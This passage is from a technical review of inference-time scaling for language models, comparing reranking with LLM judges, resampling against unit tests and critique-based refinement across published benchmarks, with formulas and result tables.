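The bound is conservative. For $p=0.6$, $q=0.8$ and eight candidates, it requires 23 comparisons per match to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy, while the iterated formula gives 97.9 per cent with three comparisons.

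A second theorem keeps $K$ fixed and increases only the number of candidates. Its proof uses the table's recurrence, which here gives a lower bound on accuracy because $q$ is now the judge's worst case. Accuracy still converges to 100 per cent, but more slowly. Once failures are rare, doubling the number of candidates multiplies the failure rate by about $2(1-q)$, or 0.4 when $q$ is 0.8.

If the judge's errors are independent, repeating each comparison can improve accuracy more than sampling more candidates. In the example, sixteen candidates with one comparison per match take 31 model calls and give 97.0 per cent accuracy. Eight candidates with three comparisons per match take 29 calls and give 97.9 per cent.

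The condition on the judge requires more than an average $q$ above 0.5, because a single type of wrong answer that the judge tends to pick over a correct one breaks the guarantee. Chen and colleagues call the condition "somewhat restricted and non-robust" and also analyse a league, which picks the candidate with the highest average win rate against several opponents. The league needs some correct solutions to have a higher average win rate than any wrong one. It can still work if the judge gets a few pairs wrong, but not if a wrong answer beats most opponents.

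The models judged their own answers. A mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B improved from 45 to 55 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64. With 16 candidates, the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 60 to 72 per cent on a harder subset. For the mixture, the knockout with eight candidates beat a majority vote over 64, even though it took only about 40 calls.

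Despite these gains, accuracy stays far below 100 per cent because many questions don't meet the conditions. Chen and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the mixture had produced both correct and wrong answers and had judged them more accurately than chance. In new trials on those questions, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 per cent before levelling off. The selection used estimates from earlier runs, so some questions with a true $q$ below 0.5 probably remained. A stricter cut-off brought accuracy closer to 100 per cent. This filter requires the correct answers, so users can't apply it in practice, but the results support the theory's account of where the gains come from.

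Results also varied by subject. On engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro test, accuracy improved with more candidates for both models and the mixture. On philosophy questions, Llama improved more than the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing two chains of reasoning can expose an error but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Choosing too hard with a flawed judge

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) study a model in which answers are numbers, so an answer can be slightly or badly wrong. The generator is a statistical regression trained on noisy examples, and its answers to a question follow a normal distribution. The judge gives higher scores to answers closer to its own estimate of the right number.

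Suppose the right answer is 10 and the generator's answers are spread around 8 with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error of a single answer is then 5. If the judge scores answers higher the closer they are to 10, taking the top-scoring answer brings this error towards zero as the number of samples grows. In this model, doubling the number of samples eventually cuts the error to a quarter.

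Now suppose the judge wrongly gives its highest score to 13. This helps at first because the generator's answers are too low. The error falls to about 0.56 with 10 samples and 0.25 with 30. With more samples, the selected answers become too high, and the error rises to 0.44 with 100 samples and 1.7 with 1,000, approaching 9 as the number grows further. A judge that scored 10.1 highest would do little harm, since the error would settle at 0.01.

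Halder and Pehlevan also let the program draw one of the $k$ answers at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$. Here $r$ is the judge's score and $T$ is a selection temperature, separate from the temperature the generator uses to write. At $T=0$ the program always picks the top-scoring answer, and at a very high $T$ the choice is uniform. If the judge is badly misaligned, the best temperature is in between, high enough to limit the damage from its mistakes but low enough to use what it gets right. Lower temperatures also narrow the range of judges for which more samples always help.

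For high temperatures, they derive an approximation that holds for any generator, any judge and any measure of loss $\ell$:

$$\text{expected loss}\approx\bar{\ell}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)}{T}+\frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{2k^2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\ell,(r-\bar r)^2\right)}{T^2}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ and $\bar r$ are the average loss and the average score. If better answers get higher scores, $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)$ is negative and reranking helps. Two samples give half of that benefit and ten give 90 per cent. $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,(r-\bar r)^2)$ is positive when the judge gives its most extreme scores, high or low, to bad answers. Its effect is zero with two samples and grows with $k$, so it can eventually outweigh the gain from the last few samples.

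The model also implies that, at temperatures above zero, the best judge has a target slightly past the right answer. This compensates for soft selection, which leaves the result too close to the generator's average.

Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions on GSM8K with several small generators, including Llama-3-8B. The judges were Mistral-7B, prompted to give a score from 0 to 10, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. The process reward model raised Llama's accuracy from 77 to 87 per cent, while Mistral raised it by only 1 percentage point. With Mistral, the best number of samples was finite and the best selection temperature was above zero. With the process reward model, errors fell almost steadily as the number of samples increased.

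A more detailed prompt for Mistral lowered the best temperature but hardly changed the best number of samples. In one example from the tests, Mistral scored a solution 0 with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one. The solution, to a problem about selling nine eggs at $2 each, said that 9 × 2 = 20 but then gave the correct final answer of 18.

Even with the process reward model, returns from extra samples diminished quickly. Halder and Pehlevan fitted a curve in which the error rate is proportional to $k^{-0.187}$ for Llama-3-8B and $k^{-0.063}$ for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where $k$ is the number of samples. At those rates, halving the error takes about 40 times as many samples for Llama and about 60,000 times as many for the DeepSeek model.

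The paper describes its language-model results as qualitative support for the theory, not as measurements of the theory's parameters. The theory assumes independent samples, and the paper leaves a careful analysis of answer distributions with several peaks or extreme outliers for later work. Multiple peaks seem likely for word problems, where many samples may share the same wrong answer. The generators sampled at a temperature of only 0.2, which tends to produce similar answers and gives any judge fewer distinct answers to choose from.

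### False positives and the limits of resampling

Instead of ranking a fixed set, a program can keep sampling until an answer passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that false positives, wrong answers that pass, put a ceiling on this method. If every correct answer passes and a wrong one passes with probability $f$, the accuracy of the accepted answer is

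$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct. With $p=0.6$ and $f=0.2$, the ceiling is 88 per cent. With the same check, a weaker generator with $p=0.1$ has a ceiling of 36 per cent, so no number of attempts lets it match the 60 per cent that the stronger generator achieves with one.

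Stroebl and colleagues tested this on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests to accept or reject programs, and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine whether accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, and several could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited sampling. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A solution that also converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

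They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computation. For some models, it was best to make no attempts when the penalty was high enough.

The finite limit comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On a single task with fixed $p$ and $f$, an accepted answer has the same expected value at every attempt, so the user should either continue until something passes or never start. Across many tasks, the easy ones pass early, and a pass on the remaining tasks is more likely to be false. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with those models when the cost was low.

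The result doesn't transfer directly to reranking. Unit tests only accept or reject a program, while a judge that ranks candidates may still rank a correct program above a false positive. The experiments also covered only code and used human-written tests that never rejected a correct program.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* reports that random sampling followed by the model's own verification kept improving as computation increased, and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-Preview on popular reasoning benchmarks. This was partly because larger pools of answers also made the verification more accurate. The result is compatible with the ceiling, which applies when the check's false-positive rate stays the same and rises if a larger pool lowers that rate.

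### Finding the best number

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to verifiers that give scores. A user can turn scores into accept-or-reject decisions by setting a threshold. The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. Dorner and colleagues prove that this curve determines accuracy on a question, both for best-of-N selection and for resampling until an answer passes. With unlimited computation, the two methods reach the same accuracy. They also prove that one generally can't predict results with many samples from results with few.

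The reason is that larger sets test a smaller and smaller part of the judge's scale. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this in a formula. Let $u$ be an answer's rank by score among all the answers the generator might give to a question, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the probability that an answer at that rank is correct. Best-of-N accuracy is then

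$$V(N)=\int_0^1Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts more weight on high ranks as $N$ grows. Half of all picks come from roughly the top 7 per cent of answers with ten candidates, and from roughly the top 1 per cent with 64. A judge that works well except in its top 1 per cent will therefore look fine in a test with ten candidates. Adding candidates can lower accuracy only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are correct less often than lower-scoring ones.

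Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 candidates per question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all on MBPP+. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second candidate onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Over-selection therefore looks like a serious problem for particular combinations, but not a general reason to keep candidate sets small.

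A user with some labelled questions can check directly whether adding candidates lowers accuracy. Scoring one pool of 32 answers per question is enough to calculate the average accuracy for every smaller number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on the number of candidates, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit gained 9.2 points on average in the six problem cases, but less than 1 point across all 65. The check doesn't cover larger pools, so accuracy that is still rising at 32 candidates may fall by 64.

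## Does refinement from a judge's critique beat greedy decoding and reranking?

Refinement with judges from 2024 was not worthwhile. In the JETTS benchmark, refined answers were on average about as good as greedy ones, and reranking with the same judge did better on the datasets where reranking helped. Later tests with stronger judges or specially trained generators favour refinement on several mathematics and programming benchmarks, but few compare it with reranking under equal conditions.

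### The refinement test in JETTS

The generator revises its greedy answer, the seed, up to nine times, using the judge's score and explanation each time. The loop ends early if the generator replies that no revision is needed. The judge then reranks all the versions, including the seed, and the top-ranked version becomes the final answer. Five of the six judges rerank by comparing every pair of versions, while the sixth, Themis, uses its ratings.

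Each judge was tested in 32 experiments, one for each combination of four generators and eight datasets. Two columns of the table give the average ratio of the refined score to the greedy score, and to the score from reranking ten sampled answers with the same judge. These averages are calculated from the results Zhou and colleagues report for each experiment. The last column gives their effective improvement ratio, which uses the smaller of the two ratios in each experiment.

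| Judge | Refined ÷ greedy | Refined ÷ reranked | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | 1.000 | 1.025 | 0.996 |
| Prometheus 7B | 1.002 | 1.019 | 0.976 |
| Prometheus 8x7B | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 1.029 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.941 |

No judge reached an effective ratio of 1. Prometheus 7B fell short even though both its averages were above 1, because refinement beat greedy decoding in some experiments and reranking in others, but seldom beat both in the same experiment.

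Themis comes first mainly because its critiques changed so little. On HumanEval+ with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the last, average and best versions all scored 63.41, so no revision changed whether a program passed its tests. Themis is also a weak reranker, which makes the second ratio easy to raise.

SFR-Judge 70B was the only judge whose critiques clearly improved on greedy decoding, and nearly all of that gain came from one generator, Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores rose by an average of 10.5 per cent, while those of the other three generators rose by 0.4 per cent.

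### Greedy decoding or reranking, but not both

Averaging the same ratios by dataset shows where refinement lost.

| Dataset | Refined ÷ greedy | Refined ÷ reranked |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| MATH | 1.018 | 0.978 |
| CHAMP | 1.004 | 1.019 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.990 | 1.016 |
| MBPP+ | 0.963 | 1.002 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.990 | 1.026 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.042 | 0.830 |
| IFEval | 1.004 | 1.017 |

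Pairwise reranking beat greedy decoding on average only on GSM8K, MATH and AlpacaEval, the same three datasets where it beat refinement. On the other five, refinement beat reranking because reranking did worse than greedy decoding, while the refined answers scored close to the greedy ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that refinement improves on either greedy decoding or reranking, but never on both. On CHAMP and IFEval, refinement does beat both on average, but its gain over greedy decoding is only 0.4 per cent.

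Refinement did beat both greedy decoding and reranking in 36 of the 192 individual experiments, though in 21 of those the effective ratio was less than 1 per cent above 1. The most convincing case is Llama-3.1-8B on CHAMP with SFR-Judge 70B as the critic, where greedy decoding solved 79 of the 270 problems, reranking 92 and refinement 98. With so many experiments, a few results like this would turn up by chance.

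Instruction following had the worst effective ratio, with a loss of about 10 per cent for SFR-Judge 12B. The loss comes from AlpacaEval, where refined answers were slightly better than greedy ones but much worse than reranked ones. Qwen2.5-32B's win rate there was 32.92 with greedy decoding, 33.27 after refinement with SFR-Judge 12B and 47.78 after reranking with the same judge.

The serious drop was on MBPP+, where 54.50 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy programs passed. After revisions guided by SFR-Judge 8B, 44.97 per cent of the last versions passed, and the final reranking raised the score only to 46.30 per cent.

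### What the revisions produced

Did the judge fail to pick good revisions, or were there few good ones to pick? Mostly the second. On every dataset, the best version in the refinement chain scored lower on average than the best of ten independently sampled answers. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, with SFR-Judge 70B as both critic and reranker:

| Answer returned | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
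| Greedy answer | 24.70 |
| Last revision | 28.47 |
| Version chosen by the judge | 29.83 |
| Best version in the chain | 32.18 |
| Sampled answer chosen by the judge | 36.71 |
| Best sampled answer | 53.47 |

Even perfect selection from the chain would have scored 4.5 points lower than this judge's reranking of ordinary samples. The critiques led the generator to new correct answers on fewer than 8 per cent of the problems, while nine fresh samples added a correct answer on almost 29 per cent.

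One reason is that the loop ended after few revisions for most pairs of judge and generator. Llama-3.1-8B revised much more than the other three generators, and it tended either to stop almost at once or to use all nine rounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may accept feedback more readily, or that its first answers needed more correction. Prometheus 7B was the judge that prompted the most revision, but the final answers scored about the same as greedy decoding. At the other extreme, when SFR-Judge 8B criticised Qwen2.5-32B's answers to MATH, every version scored 57.10, the same as the seed.

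A version picked at random from the chain was about as good as the greedy answer, so longer chains didn't steadily improve the answers. Even with Llama-3.1-8B, the final reranking chose the seed more often than any other version.

The final reranking therefore had little room to improve the score. With SFR-Judge 70B, it added an average of only 0.1 percentage points over taking the last version. It can also take 90 calls to the judge, so a user who refines could usually skip it. The exceptions are judges whose critiques make responses worse, such as SFR-Judge 12B on MBPP+, where reranking recovered about four of the ten points that Llama-3.1-8B had lost.

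### Praise for wrong answers, complaints about right ones

Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 of the refinements and found two common faults in the critiques. Some judges gave high scores to wrong answers because the answers were clearly written. Others criticised minor style issues in answers that were already correct.

In an example of the first fault, a problem asks how many squares in a 5 × 5 grid contain the centre square. The right count is 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 19, for squares from 1 × 1 up to 5 × 5. Qwen2.5-72B counted four 3 × 3 squares instead of nine and answered 14. SFR-Judge 70B wrote that the solution was "concise and easy to follow" and counted the squares accurately. The critique gave the generator no error to correct, and the answer remained 14.

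In the second example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly found that the cosine of an angle was −24/25. The same judge confirmed that the solution was accurate but objected that it had more steps than necessary. This objection led to further revisions, and the example ran for six rounds.

These examples fit the scores. The first fault ends a chain before it has corrected anything, and the second keeps a chain going when it should stop. Zhou and colleagues call the critiques "currently ineffective", which is fair for the judges they tested.

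### What the JETTS design can't settle

The experiment started refinement from one answer per question, the greedy solution. If that solution uses an approach that can't work, all nine revisions may keep it, whereas nine new samples can each use a different one.

Most of the judges also wrote each critique while rating a single answer, which is their weaker format. Part of refinement's disadvantage may therefore come from how the judges were prompted rather than from revision itself.

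The judges date from 2024, and the generators had no special training in using feedback. *CompassJudger-2*, released in July 2025, gives some evidence that the judge matters. It reports that in a test on open-ended questions, every generator scored higher after revising its answers using the new judge's critiques, while critiques from RISE-Judge, an older 7-billion-parameter judge, often lowered the scores. The test compares revised answers with first answers but not with reranked ones, so it doesn't show whether refinement beats reranking.

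### The same judges as critics and rerankers

The closest later comparison is *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges in both reranking and refinement with the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B. The generator sampled 128 solutions for each problem. For reranking, the judge scored all of them, and the highest-scoring solution became the answer. For refinement, the generator started from one of those solutions and revised it up to three times.

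Their own judge is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to check a solution twice. It works forwards from the given facts, then separately works backwards from the conclusion to see whether the problem supports it. Both checks can run Python code. For reranking, the judge averages the confidence of the two checks. For refinement, it accepts a solution only if it passes both checks, and otherwise writes suggestions for the generator.

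The table compares the third revision with reranking of all 128 solutions. MATH500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, Gaokao2023 comes from China's university entrance exam, and AIME24 has 30 competition problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Judge | MATH500, reranked | MATH500, refined | Gaokao2023, reranked | Gaokao2023, refined | AIME24, reranked | AIME24, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
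| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.2 | 58.8 | 35.6 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0 | 66.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 51.8 | 67.8 | 40.0 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 84.8 | 51.9 | 69.6 | 36.7 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 69.4 | 85.8 | 48.6 | 73.0 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| Trained 4B judge | 79.0 | 89.8 | 57.4 | 76.4 | 53.3 | 33.0 |

On MATH500 and Gaokao2023, refinement beat reranking by 10 to 25 points with all six judges, the opposite of the JETTS result on MATH. Refinement used at most three revisions, while reranking required the judge to check 128 solutions. On GSM8K the differences were small, with the trained judge scoring 93.3 per cent by reranking and 94.1 by refinement.

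Most of the improvement from the trained judge's critiques came in the first round, which raised accuracy on MATH500 to 84.2 per cent. The second and third rounds added 5.0 and 0.6 percentage points. In the first round, only 0.6 per cent of the problems went from right to wrong.

A judge that is better at mathematics than the generator could reveal the solution in its critique, whereas as a reranker it can only choose among the generator's attempts. This may explain much of the gain with Qwen3-4B and the DeepSeek model, which both reason at length before answering. It can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B, where the generator criticised its own work and refinement still scored 15 points higher on MATH500.

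The result reversed on AIME24, where reranking with the trained judge solved 16 of the 30 problems and refinement solved 10. On problems that the generator rarely solves, 128 attempts are much more likely to include a correct solution than one attempt with three revisions. The starting solutions may also have been unlucky, since only 4 of the 30 were correct. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance as a reranker on MATH500, yet its picks on AIME24 were right more than twice as often as the starting solutions. That would be surprising if the starting solutions were typical of the pool.

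These results are weaker evidence about greedy decoding, because the comparison includes neither a greedy baseline nor a majority vote. The generator sampled at temperature 1, and about 47 per cent of its starting answers to MATH500 were right. Greedy decoding might have done noticeably better. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the first-round gains and losses imply a starting score of 47.0 with five of the judges but 43.2 with the trained one, although all six supposedly began from the same solutions. An error of four points wouldn't reverse the result on MATH500, where the trained judge's refined score is almost 11 points higher than its reranked score.

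### Proofs and competition programs

Larger gains appear on olympiad proofs, though the comparison is looser. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write, check and revise proofs. They prompted the model to list faults in each proof and separate critical errors from gaps in the justification. An optional step removes mistaken complaints before the model revises the proof. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times.

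The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang give the score as about 85.7 per cent. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested the same models by sampling 32 solutions to each problem and having each model pick one of its own. The scores were 31.6 per cent for Gemini, 21.4 per cent for Grok-4 and 38.1 per cent for GPT-5.

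A gap of almost 50 points is too large to be grading noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, because the pipeline also used different prompts and could run several times on each problem. Its first attempts tended to use up Gemini's reasoning tokens, so each later step provided more tokens for reasoning as well as feedback. On a university competition held after the code's release, MathArena itself ran the pipeline with Gemini and scored it at 94.5 per cent, against 57.7 for the model alone. That result supports the gain over a single answer, but not over reranking.

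Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, removed one limitation of JETTS by training the generator to revise programs. They trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B on whole sequences of writing, checking and revising, rewarding it for each correct program and each correct verdict on a program.

At test time, the model works on a problem in 16 separate threads of up to 16 rounds each. It checks every program several times. If all the verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise, the model revises the program using one of the negative verdicts. The system returns the program with the most positive verdicts from any thread or round. Ties go to the earlier round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct program.

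On 456 hard competition problems, the returned program was correct about as often as at least one of 16 independent samples from the underlying model was. Refinement therefore did about as well as a perfect reranker would have with those 16 samples (oracle selection). But the full system can write up to 256 programs per problem and used an average of 7.6 million tokens. A reranker with that budget could choose from many more than 16 samples. The extra training may also have improved the model's first attempts.

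*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refinement with majority vote. A separate supervisor model criticises individual steps of the generator's reasoning. Revision beat a majority vote over five samples by 5.0 points on the science questions of GPQA and by 8.3 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. When the same supervisor commented only on the final answer, the GPQA score was lower than the generator's unaided score.

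The choice between refinement and reranking matters less in systems that alternate them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a proof-writing system in which a panel of judges scores and criticises every proof. If the panel doesn't unanimously accept one, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Three versions of the generator then each write four revisions of every selected proof, for a total of up to 192 per round. After the search, the judges evaluate the finalists again with a much larger budget and choose the proof to submit.

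## Why does refinement stall or do harm, and what feedback makes it work?

Refinement lowers accuracy when the generator changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which happens easily when most first answers are already right. It stalls when the critique doesn't identify the mistake, or when the generator repeats the mistake despite a good critique. The feedback that helps most contains information the generator didn't have, such as a failed test or a requirement the answer doesn't meet.

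### The balance of repairs and damage

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that become right after revision, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of right answers that become wrong. Accuracy after one revision is then

$$a'=a(1-d)+(1-a)r$$

The change is $(1-a)r-ad$, so revision raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{r}{d}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

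If half the first answers are right, refinement raises accuracy as long as the repair rate exceeds the damage rate. When 85 per cent are right, the repair rate must be about 5.7 times the damage rate just to break even, and at 95 per cent it must be 19 times. If the generator first gets 850 of 1,000 problems right, repairing 20 per cent of the 150 wrong answers gains 30 problems, but damaging 5 per cent of the right ones loses 42.5, so accuracy falls to 83.75 per cent.

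In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) uses the same equation to study 29 open models that revised their own answers without outside feedback. The next table shows four cases, with ratios calculated from Zhang's counts. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model and task | First accuracy (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | Ratio | Break-even ratio | Change (points) |
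|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The 8B model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. This gain probably overstates what revision can do. The same model solved 85.67 per cent of GSM8K with greedy decoding in JETTS, so something in Zhang's first prompt or token limit probably lowered its initial score, and the second pass gave it another chance to solve the problems.

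Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so every changed answer either repairs a wrong answer or damages a right one. Zhang also tested five revision instructions on 11 models, using the same first answers to BoolQ each time. Average accuracy fell with all five, and stronger instructions to change the answer increased damage more than repairs. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which prompts that make a model better at fixing wrong answers tend to make it worse at keeping right ones.

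If the two rates stay constant, the equation also predicts what happens over many rounds. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$a_t=U-(1-r-d)^t\,(U-a_0),\qquad U=\frac{r}{r+d}$$

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a formula in which accuracy converges to a fixed level $U$. If each round repairs 20 per cent of wrong answers and damages 5 per cent of right ones, $U$ is 80 per cent, whatever the generator's starting accuracy. Refinement therefore helps a generator that starts at 60 per cent but harms one that starts at 85. The repair rate probably drops after the first round because the remaining errors are harder, so most loops should level off sooner than the formula predicts.

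### The early dispute about self-correction

The early gains from Self-Refine varied widely by task. GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent when Madaan and colleagues had it revise its own dialogue replies, but no model gained more than 0.2 points on GSM8K. The gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that this outside information explained much of the success that earlier papers reported. They had models answer, review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model itself decided when to stop. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice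 test.

| Model and dataset | First answer | Round 1, unaided | Round 2, unaided | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

With the answer key, the model never revises a right answer, so the damage rate is zero. The model also gets more attempts at the questions it got wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among the remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 per cent it reached by revising its answers with the key.

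Huang and colleagues also found a task where the critique had mostly supplied an instruction that belonged in the original prompt. The model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and Madaan and colleagues had reported that refinement raised coverage from 44 to 67 per cent of the concepts. Their first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first answers covered 81.8 per cent, and refinement lowered this to 75.1.

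Newer models do sometimes improve their answers without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found the largest gains on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.64 to 93.59 per cent without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and DeepSeek V3.1's rose from 78.63 to 92.74 per cent.

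On multiple-choice questions from HLE, some revisions look more like second guesses than corrections. When Claude Haiku 4.5's first answer was right, its second was right only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the first was wrong. Its overall gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer at temperature 0, so even the clear gains they found may come partly from the extra attempt.

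Refinement can do harm even when answers are easy to check. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on this game from 84.69 to 52.04 per cent. It corrected 5 per cent of all answers and turned 38 per cent from right to wrong. Formatting may account for some of these losses. With another method, o3-mini's score fell from 86.73 per cent to zero, which suggests that the grading program couldn't read its revised answers.

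Wan and colleagues had more success when the model described the problem before revising. It listed the variables and constraints, identified the type of problem, and then wrote a new solution with this description in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's average over five tasks rose from 30 to 54 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 69 to 72. Like the missing instruction in the concept task, the description might have helped just as much on the first attempt.

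### Wrong drafts lead to similar mistakes

A refinement prompt contains the old answer, and a wrong answer in the prompt makes similar errors more likely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. They chose problems on which strong open models had produced both right and wrong answers. Each model attempted each problem 16 times from scratch and 16 times with a wrong draft in the prompt and an instruction to check the draft first.

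| Model | HMMT 2025, fresh (%) | HMMT 2025, after wrong draft (%) | GPQA, fresh (%) | GPQA, after wrong draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.63 | 20.54 | 46.97 | 16.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.01 | 48.51 | 58.24 | 35.70 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.36 | 65.48 | 66.81 | 49.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.70 | 36.90 | 57.62 | 34.19 |
| GPT-5 | 91.07 | 84.82 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.40 | 99.40 | – | – |

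The repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that a model corrects. GPT-OSS-20B repaired about 21 per cent of the wrong drafts on HMMT, but it would have solved 59 per cent of the same problems by starting again without the draft. The strongest models lost little or no accuracy by working from a wrong draft, though the HMMT subset has only 21 problems and was nearly too easy for Gemini 3 Pro.

Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B in an ordinary refinement loop, where the draft could be right or wrong. Its accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote over independent samples kept improving.

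One experiment tested what models take from a draft using Game of 24, where each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations. The distance between two solutions was the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than fresh solutions were, so the models were reusing parts of its structure.

Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks even when models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at drafts that the model itself had correctly rejected. In these cases, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than when answering from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its from-scratch accuracy. A judge can therefore correctly reject an answer and still not get a better one.

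Cleaning up the draft helps more. In one method, the model first plans a solution without the draft, then keeps only the draft's correct and useful steps. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's GPQA score after a wrong draft from 16.86 to 43.70 per cent, close to the 46.97 it reached from scratch. But the method at least doubles the computation, and a user could use the extra computation for a fresh attempt instead.

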